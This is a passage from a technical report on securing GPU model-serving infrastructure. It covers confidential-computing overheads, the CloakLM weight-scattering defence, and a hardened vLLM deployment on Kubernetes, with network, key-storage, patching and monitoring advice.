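Without protection, a whole step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the extra 2.2 milliseconds cut throughput by a third. With larger batches, each step takes longer and produces more tokens, so the same delay reduces throughput by a smaller fraction. Software can also record a series of GPU programs and launch them all with one command, which removes most of the extra time.

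Standard SGLang normally copies new tokens back to the host while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for each copy. The modified version moves the copying to a separate worker. With several GPUs, some performance loss remains because the GPUs encrypt their traffic to each other. MiniMax-M2.7 lost only about 1.5% on four GPUs, but 14.4% on eight when its answers were short.

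Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing small performance losses. However, they ran each pair of tests on the same machine and published the poor results along with the good ones. An operator should expect a loss of perhaps a third before adapting the software and a few percent afterwards.

To convert a loss into hardware, divide the number of GPUs by the share of throughput that remains. Suppose a service needs 100 B200s without protection:

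3% lost: 100 ÷ 0.97 = 103.1, so 104 GPUs

38.9% lost: 100 ÷ 0.611 = 163.7, so 164 GPUs

The larger loss requires 64 extra GPUs, not 39, because each added GPU is slower too. Adapting the software would save 60 of them.

Users also wait longer for an answer to begin. With standard SGLang and 64 requests at once, the average time to the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. On the H200, with one request at a time, it rose by 38% for the shortest prompts and 11% for prompts of 1,024 tokens.

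### Start-up time and lost sharing

Attestation adds little to server startup time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest the VM and its GPU, plus 0.015 seconds for the application. The verifier ran on the same host, and they skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass, so attestation would probably take somewhat longer in a real service.

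Loading the model can take longer than attestation. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 51.6 GB per second without protection. In confidential mode, they measured 3.5 GB per second in one test and about 10 in another. For a model with 70 GB of weights, that means:

70 ÷ 51.6 = 1.4 seconds without protection

70 ÷ 3.5 = 20 seconds in the slower confidential test

This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it does for one that starts whenever a customer sends a request.

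Being unable to share GPUs may cost operators more than the encryption does. NVIDIA's guide lists both MIG and MPS as unsupported in confidential mode, so an operator who now serves seven small tenants from seven MIG partitions of one GPU would need seven GPUs. Separate GPUs would also eliminate the signals that leak between MIG partitions, but few operators would buy six more GPUs for that alone.

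A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that Intel's confidential VMs reduced throughput by less than 10% when a model ran on one CPU. Generating text with Llama 2 7B in small batches cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on the CPU, but the CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

### CloakLM: scattering the model in memory

CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, is for model owners who can't use confidential computing or want another layer of protection. It assumes that the owner controls the VM and can trust its software, including the GPU driver. It also assumes that the attacker is outside the VM and can copy the GPU's raw memory or record traffic between the GPU and the host, but can't see the tables that show where each part of the model is.

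Normally, the regular layout of the weights makes up for the missing page tables. CloakLM removes that regularity by loading the layers in random order and scattering each one across memory in 2 MB pages. The server's own page tables still point to the right data, so the model works as before. CloakLM also fills the connection to the host with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.

The researchers tested it with three models on L40S GPUs. Without it, they could reassemble up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even a 64 MB model in that time. They had no hardware to record the traffic, so they simulated that attack on a small image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is the same as guessing between two classes.

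Answers did not take measurably longer. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can repeat this while the server runs, and doing so every 1,500 steps did not noticeably slow the service.

These are good results against the attacks tested, but the weights remain unencrypted. A thief who takes over the host's software could read the page tables and undo the scattering. A model adapted from a public one may also be easier to reassemble, because the thief could compare each page with the public weights. CloakLM doesn't hide prompts, so it protects the model's owner more than it protects customers.

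### Which attacks each option blocks

Researchers have tested few of these combinations directly, so most entries below are inferred from how each option works. Both VM columns assume that each tenant has a whole GPU, with NVIDIA's driver and toolkit inside the guest VM.

| Attack | gVisor | MicroVM | Confidential VM | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel flaw, from a container | Blocks most | Confines to the guest | Confines to the guest | No |
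| NVIDIA toolkit flaw | No | Confines to the guest | Confines to the guest | No |
| NVIDIA driver flaw | Blocks some | Confines to the guest | Confines to the guest | No |
| Escape from a VM to the host | Not applicable | No | Other tenants' data stays encrypted | No |
| Host administrator copies GPU memory | No | No | Yes | Only if the page tables stay secret |
| Recording of traffic to the GPU | No | No | Yes | Makes weights harder to rebuild |
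| Data left on the GPU by the last tenant | No | Depends on the provider | Yes, after a reset | No |
| TEE.fail | No | No | No | No |
| Flaw in the inference server, or a stolen API key | No | No | No | No |

### A virtual machine per tenant, or hardened containers

Providers that run code for strangers have good reason to give each tenant a VM. This limits the damage from most flaws in the kernel, the driver and NVIDIA's toolkit to the attacker's own VM, and reduces speed by perhaps a few percent. The GPU capacity that small tenants leave idle is a larger expense. A provider whose customers need protection from the provider itself has to use confidential VMs.

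A company that runs only its own models, in images it builds itself, has less to gain from stronger isolation, because an escape would expose its own services to each other rather than one customer's data to a rival. Hardened containers let it share GPUs through MIG or MPS, use the normal monitoring tools and install driver updates in one place. It could spend the money it saves on faster updates and better control of its keys, which address attacks that a VM doesn't stop.

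That argument fails if outsiders can run code in the containers, which a doctored model file or a flaw in vLLM could allow. A company that chooses containers should still keep servers that accept public requests or load unreviewed models on separate machines from its most valuable models and data.

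## Official guidance and a worked secure deployment

Official guides already contain many of the settings that block or limit the attacks described so far. Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone's *Application Container Security Guide* (2017), which the US standards agency NIST published as SP 800-190, is one of the oldest still in use. Its advice on images covers known flaws, malware, untrusted sources and secrets stored in plain text, according to the outline in Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide*. The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), from the US agencies NSA and CISA, turns similar advice into Kubernetes settings.

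Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three levels. Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline forbids known ways of gaining extra privileges, and Restricted follows current hardening practice but breaks some software. An administrator can make Kubernetes reject pods that don't meet a chosen level.

### Tested advice, expert judgement and missing GPU rules

The advice to use user namespaces has some of the best evidence behind it. Kubernetes (2025) points to demonstrations in which user namespaces mitigated CVE-2024-21626, the "Leaky Vessels" flaw in runc, and CVE-2022-0492, the kernel flaw that CISA later reported in criminal use. Measurements also support the advice to separate customers' prompt caches. Most of the NSA and CISA guide, such as its advice on read-only files and separate networks, is sensible expert judgement without figures for how many attacks each measure stops.

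Some of the advice is also out of date. In 2022, NSA and CISA considered many rootless container engines too experimental for production. In April 2026, Kubernetes declared user namespaces, which give much of the same protection, ready for general use.

GPUs are the largest gap in the official guidance. The NSA and CISA guide has no section on them, and the Pod Security Standards have no rule about them. A pod can meet every requirement of the Restricted level and still send commands to a driver it shares with other tenants, or run on a GPU with error correction turned off.

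A pod can get GPUs that Kubernetes never assigned to it. Kubernetes normally allocates GPUs through a plugin, but a container can bypass the plugin by setting `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*. NVIDIA recommends that only management containers, such as monitoring agents, use the variable. Since version 25.10 of the GPU Operator, these containers normally also have to select the `nvidia` runtime class. The Restricted level allows both the variable and the runtime class, so an administrator should add a rule that stops tenants' pods from using either.

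NVIDIA's management pods can't meet even the Baseline level. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* explains that the pods installing the driver and toolkit need privileged mode and access to the host's processes. The administrator has to exempt their namespace from the rules and keep everyone else out of it.

### A vLLM server on Kubernetes

Suppose a company serves its own text model to customers with vLLM. The weights are in private cloud storage, and the model can look up facts through one outside service, a paid web search API. The company runs four pods:

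- A proxy checks customers' keys and forwards their requests.
- A download pod fetches each new version of the weights, writes it to a storage volume and exits.
- The vLLM pod mounts that volume read-only and answers requests on one GPU.
- A tool server holds the search key and runs searches for the model.

Kubernetes applies network rules to a whole pod, so if the download ran inside the vLLM pod, the server would keep the downloader's network access to cloud storage for as long as it ran.

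The table lists the vLLM pod's settings:

| Setting | Failure it prevents | Required by Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | An intruder has root in the container, which two of the 2025 runc attacks needed | Yes |
| `hostUsers: false` (user namespace) | Root in the container is also root on the host after an escape | No |
| All capabilities dropped | An intruder reads or alters a neighbouring container's traffic, as Wiz did at Replicate | Yes |
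| `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | An exploit uses a rare system call to attack the kernel | Yes |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | A program with special file permissions gives an intruder root | Yes |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | An intruder changes the server's code or installs tools | No |
| No `hostPath` volumes | An intruder reaches the host's files or the Docker socket | Yes |
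| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | An intruder uses the pod's token to control the cluster | No |
| Image named by digest | A malicious new release starts running without review | No |
| Inbound traffic only from the proxy | Strangers reach functions and ports that have no key check | No |
| Outbound traffic only to the tool server | An intruder sends out data or fetches cloud credentials | No |
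| Dedicated GPU nodes | An escape exposes unrelated services on the same host | No |

A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image, but a publisher can move a label such as `latest` to a different image. Pinning to a digest keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to review and adopt new versions regularly. The company should pin the model's version too.

Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that Kubernetes stops enforcing the non-root rule for pods with a user namespace, because their root user has no special privileges on the host. The company should still set a non-root user in case the namespace has a flaw. Neither setting would have stopped the attack on the NVIDIA toolkit's hook, which ran on the host before the container's own program started.

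In Kubernetes, an administrator can taint GPU nodes to keep away pods that lack a matching toleration. However, a tenant who can edit their own pod can add the toleration, so the administrator also needs to restrict who may use it.

### Settings that can break a GPU server

User namespaces need Linux 6.3 in practice, along with recent container software such as runc 1.2 and containerd 2.0. Every file system the pod mounts must also support ID-mapped mounts, which let the kernel translate file owners without changing anything on disk. Before these existed, Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file in a volume, which made pods with large volumes slow to start, according to Kubernetes (2026). NFS, a common way to share one copy of a model between machines, doesn't support ID-mapped mounts on Linux, so the company in the example keeps its weights on an ext4 volume.

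Kubernetes' *Non-root Containers And Devices* (2021) warns that user and group settings can stop a container from using an accelerator. NVIDIA's device files are usually open to every user, so NVIDIA GPUs should still work, but Kubernetes' page on user namespaces doesn't discuss GPUs. The company should test the settings on one node running its own driver version before requiring them everywhere.

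Read-only files can cause trouble for programs that write to their own directories at runtime (Kubernetes, 2021). vLLM is one of them, because it compiles GPU code and caches the result. The company can mount an empty writable volume and set `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT` to its path. Several servers could start faster by sharing one cache, but vLLM's *Security* warns that the server loads cached files without verifying them and that some can run code. An intruder who could write to a shared cache might take over every server that used it.

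When vLLM splits a model across several GPUs, its processes exchange data through `/dev/shm`, a shared-memory directory that container runtimes often limit to 64 MB. Some operators avoid this limit by setting `hostIPC: true`, which gives the container access to the host's shared memory. The Baseline level forbids that setting, and Kubernetes doesn't allow it with a user namespace. A memory-backed volume mounted at `/dev/shm` gives the server enough room without exposing the host's shared memory, though its contents count towards the container's memory limit.

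Servers that spread a model over several machines sometimes use the host's network directly for speed, but this also conflicts with user namespaces. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes allowing the two together.

### What may reach the server and what may leave it

By default, any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to any other. NSA and CISA recommend a policy that blocks all traffic except the connections each pod needs. The cluster's network plugin must support such policies. In the example, the vLLM pod may connect only to the tool server. If the pod could also reach the cluster's name service, an intruder could hide small amounts of data, such as a key, in name lookups, so it is safer to give the tool server a fixed address.

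Besides checking keys, the proxy should forward only the paths customers need, here `/v1/chat/completions`, and reject everything else. vLLM's own key check covers only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`, so anyone who can reach the server can use `/invocations` to query the model or `/pause` to stop it from answering, without a key. The proxy should also limit how many answers a client can request for one prompt. vLLM allows up to 16,384 by default, and the vLLM project suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public services.

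Blocking inbound traffic also protects ports the operator may not know about. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026) describes one such port, through which the main server in a multi-machine deployment broadcast internal data to any client that connected. PyTorch, which vLLM uses, can open another such port even on a single machine.

Outbound rules should block the cloud metadata service, which gave Wiz's researchers the credentials they used at Hugging Face. If the company later accepts image URLs, it also has to list the permitted domains with `--allowed-media-domains` and turn off redirects. OSV argues that the server itself should make this check, because a system in front of it can't easily tell a download the server needs from one a malicious client requested. vLLM accepts any domain unless the operator sets a list, whereas the model server described in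 OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* blocks all outside addresses by default.

Customers who share a vLLM server also share its prompt cache. vLLM cites research in which response times revealed almost perfectly whether a prefix of eight tokens was in the cache. Salting is off by default, but the proxy can prevent this leak by adding a `cache_salt`, a long random value, to each request. Only requests with the same salt share cached text, so each customer needs a separate one.

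Images need another precaution because clients may label an image with an identifier so that vLLM can recognize it later. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, the server uses the first image for both, and the second customer may receive output based on the first customer's image. The proxy can prevent this by removing the identifiers, so that vLLM identifies each image by its contents.

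Triton needs a proxy too. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that Triton does not sandbox code that comes with a model, so that code has the server's access to files, credentials and the network. NVIDIA recommends leaving the model control mode at `none`, which prevents clients from loading new models. Operators should also block access to the shared-memory functions if no client uses them, since Wiz's attack on Triton depended on them.

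### Where to store keys

The company has to protect its customers' keys, the download pod's access to cloud storage, and the search key, none of which the vLLM pod needs.

Kubernetes stores credentials in objects called Secrets, but by default it only encodes them in base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. For example, `cGFzc3dvcmQ=` decodes to "password". Secrets are kept in etcd, the cluster's database, so a thief with a copy of the database or an old backup can read them all. Amazon's Kubernetes service, however, has encrypted this data by default since March 2025 on clusters running version 1.28 or later, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now envelope encrypts all Kubernetes API data by default* (2025).

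The main ways to store credentials protect against different thefts:

| Method | Thief copies etcd | Intruder controls a control-plane host | Intruder controls the container that uses the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Secret | Key readable | Key readable | Key readable |
| Encryption with a local key | Protected | Key readable | Key readable |
| Encryption with an outside key service | Protected | Readable while the intruder can use the service | Key readable |
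| External vault | Key not stored there | Intruder can start a pod that fetches it | Key readable |
| Workload identity | No fixed key to steal | Intruder can request temporary credentials | Temporary credentials readable |

When Secrets are encrypted with a local key, the key file is on the same machine as the program that uses it. Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest* calls this only a moderate improvement over no encryption. An external key management service (KMS) keeps the main key elsewhere, and Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* recommends version 2 of the KMS interface. With either method, existing Secrets stay unencrypted until someone rewrites them.

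Encryption doesn't stop people or programs with read permission from seeing Secrets. According to Kubernetes guidance, permission to list Secrets also reveals their contents, and anyone who can start a pod that uses a Secret can read that Secret. The kubelet can read every Secret mounted on its node, according to AWS's *Data encryption and secrets management*. The company should therefore run the tool server in a separate namespace and on a separate node, so that an attacker who escapes from the vLLM container doesn't find the search key on the host.

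An external vault is a service that stores credentials, records who fetches them and can replace them in one place. Kubernetes can mount a vault's credentials as files in authorized pods. This keeps them out of etcd unless the operator also copies them into ordinary Secrets.

Files are usually safer than environment variables for storing API keys. Programs pass their environment to the programs they start, and crash reports often include it. In one multi-machine setup, vLLM copies all but a short list of the main process's variables to its workers on other machines, so a key set only on the main machine would be readable on all of them. Kubernetes can also update a mounted file while a pod runs, but changing a variable requires a restart.

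Workload identity avoids the fixed key. The download pod receives a short-lived token that proves which service account it runs under, and exchanges that token with the cloud provider for temporary credentials. The company can limit these credentials to reading one model's files. The pod can have this token even with the automatic Kubernetes token switched off, because an administrator can request a token that only the cloud provider accepts. Workload identity doesn't help with the search API if that API only accepts a fixed key.

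### A gateway that keeps outside keys away from the model

The tool server is a small gateway. When the model needs a search, the request goes through these steps:

1. vLLM sends the search terms to the tool server. It has no search key.
2. The tool server checks that the request comes from the vLLM pod, asks for an ordinary search and stays within the day's budget.
3. It adds the search key and sends the request to the provider.
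4. It returns the results without the key and records the size and cost of the request.

An intruder in the vLLM pod could still run searches, but only within the budget and until the company removes the intruder. The intruder couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere. The tool server must not forward requests to addresses the caller chooses, because an intruder could then have it send the key to their own server.

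Larger companies often use one gateway for all their model providers. This makes keys easier to replace and costs easier to track, but it concentrates the risk, as the LiteLLM compromise showed, and a break-in can also expose many teams' prompts. A company can reduce the risk by giving its most sensitive services a separate gateway, closing the administration page to ordinary users and pinning the gateway's software versions. It should also let the gateway connect only to the providers it uses, which would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out what it stole.

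### Separate keys, limits and rotation

Each service should have its own key. If the search tool, a test program and a customer chatbot share one, cancelling it stops all three, and the bill doesn't show which of them leaked it.

A spending limit restricts the loss even if nobody notices the theft. Take a model account with a firm limit of $100 a day and a thief who uses it over a three-day weekend:

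$100 × 3 = $300

At the worst-case rate Sysdig calculated for Claude 2, an account without a limit would lose far more:

$46,080 × 3 = $138,240

The limit has to stop requests, because an alert may arrive hours late. A thief can also use up the limit and cut off the real service, so the company should set it somewhat above normal use and add a second alert well below it.

Rotation limits how long a stolen key works. If a company replaces keys every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another 15 days on average. Rotation can't replace limits and alerts, since one thief tried stolen credentials within ten seconds. For a routine change, the company should create the new key, switch the service to it, check that nothing still uses the old one, and then cancel it.

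After a leak, the order depends on where the key was. If someone published it by mistake, the company can start with step 2:

1. If an intruder may still be in the server, cut off its network access but keep it for investigation. Otherwise the intruder can steal the replacement key too.
2. Cancel the leaked key. If the service can't stop, create the replacement first, but take minutes over it, not days.
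3. Check the provider's records for what the thief did with the key, and cancel any new keys or accounts the thief created.
4. Replace every other credential that the same server or machine could read.
5. Start a clean server from a reviewed image with the new credentials.
6. Fix the cause and remove the old key from code, images and logs. This can wait, because a cancelled key no longer works.
7. Tell affected customers, and dispute the charges with the provider.

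Laws or contracts may require the company to notify customers sooner.

### What to patch first

NSA and CISA recommend prompt updates in general terms, but it is more useful to prioritize updates by what an attacker can already reach. The company in the example should first patch flaws in its proxy, gateway or vLLM that strangers can exploit without an API key. It should then patch the host's kernel and NVIDIA's driver, which an intruder in the container could attack. Flaws in runc and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that require a malicious image can wait slightly longer, because the company builds its own images.

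A public GPU cloud should reverse this order. Its customers can already run code and supply images, so flaws in the toolkit, runc, the driver and the kernel come before most flaws in inference servers. Any operator should move a flaw to the top once attackers are known to exploit it in software the operator runs.

Severity scores are a poor substitute for this kind of reasoning, as the 2025 runc flaws and Wiz's attack on Triton showed.

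Administrators also have to check which copy of the toolkit they run, because updating it on the host doesn't update the copy that the GPU Operator installs. NVIDIA's list of GPU Operator flaws gives the fixed versions of both the toolkit and the GPU Operator, but it omits CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2026-24260, so administrators should also follow NVIDIA's security bulletins.

Driver updates interrupt work, because the libraries in each container must match the driver on the host. The operator usually has to empty a node, update it and start its servers again. Suppose a cluster has 20 GPU nodes, can spare two at a time and needs 45 minutes for each pair:

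10 pairs × 45 minutes = 7.5 hours

An operator without spare GPUs has to interrupt the service or postpone the update, so some idle capacity is worth paying for.

### What monitoring can and can't see

Kubernetes can record every request to its API, but this audit log is off by default. NSA and CISA recommend turning it on and sending the records to a system outside the cluster, where an intruder can't delete them. Requests for Secrets should be logged in less detail, or the log may contain the Secrets themselves. An alert when one account reads many Secrets would catch some thefts early.

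Monitoring software on each host can track system calls, new processes and network connections. A vLLM server does much the same thing all day, so unusual behaviour stands out. The company should investigate if the server starts a command shell, tries to write to a read-only directory or attempts a connection that the network policy blocks. Use of a stolen customer key looks normal on the host, but the proxy's records can reveal it by showing perhaps ten times the usual number of tokens.

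These tools capture little of what happens on the GPU. They can record which process opens a GPU and many of its requests to the driver, but not the work it sends through mapped memory or which GPU memory its code reads. A tenant who searches the GPU for leftover data or times another tenant's work may therefore look like any other customer.

NVIDIA's monitoring software also reports memory use, load and error counts. A sudden rise in memory errors is worth checking immediately, because it may come from a Rowhammer attack. Side-channel attacks may cause no errors, so operators have to prevent them by not sharing the hardware.

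Stronger isolation also hides activity from the host. With gVisor, monitoring tools on the host record the sandbox's system calls instead of the application's. With a virtual machine, the monitoring software has to run inside the guest, where a cloud provider may have no right to install it.

### Minimum measures for three kinds of operator

A single team with little time should first close the server to the internet and set spending limits on its API keys. Both steps are quick, and they address the attacks that honeypots record most often. A company cluster needs rules that Kubernetes enforces, because some teams may not choose safe settings. The operator of a public GPU cloud has to assume that some customers are attackers.

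| Area | Single team | Company cluster | Public GPU cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Non-root container without privileged mode or the Docker socket | Restricted level and user namespaces; separate nodes for public servers | A virtual machine for each tenant |
| GPU | Whole GPU; error correction on | Share only between teams that trust each other | Whole GPU for each tenant; error correction on; test that memory is clear before reuse |
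| Network | Server reachable only from its own machine or through a VPN | Block by default; proxy with a list of allowed paths | Separate network for each tenant; no access to metadata or management systems |
| Keys | One key per service, with a firm spending limit | Encrypted Secrets, workload identity and a gateway | No shared credentials on hosts that run tenants' code |
| Updates | Weekly, and at once for serious flaws in the server | Public-facing software first | Toolkit, runtime, driver and kernel first, with spare nodes |
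| Monitoring | Alerts on spending | Audit log, host monitoring and GPU errors | The same, plus alerts for attempts to reach the host |

A cloud that also sells confidential containers needs separate nodes for them. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* explains that a node set up for confidential containers can't run ordinary GPU containers at the same time. The provider therefore has to decide how many GPUs to reserve for each kind of container, and keep spare nodes of both kinds for urgent updates.
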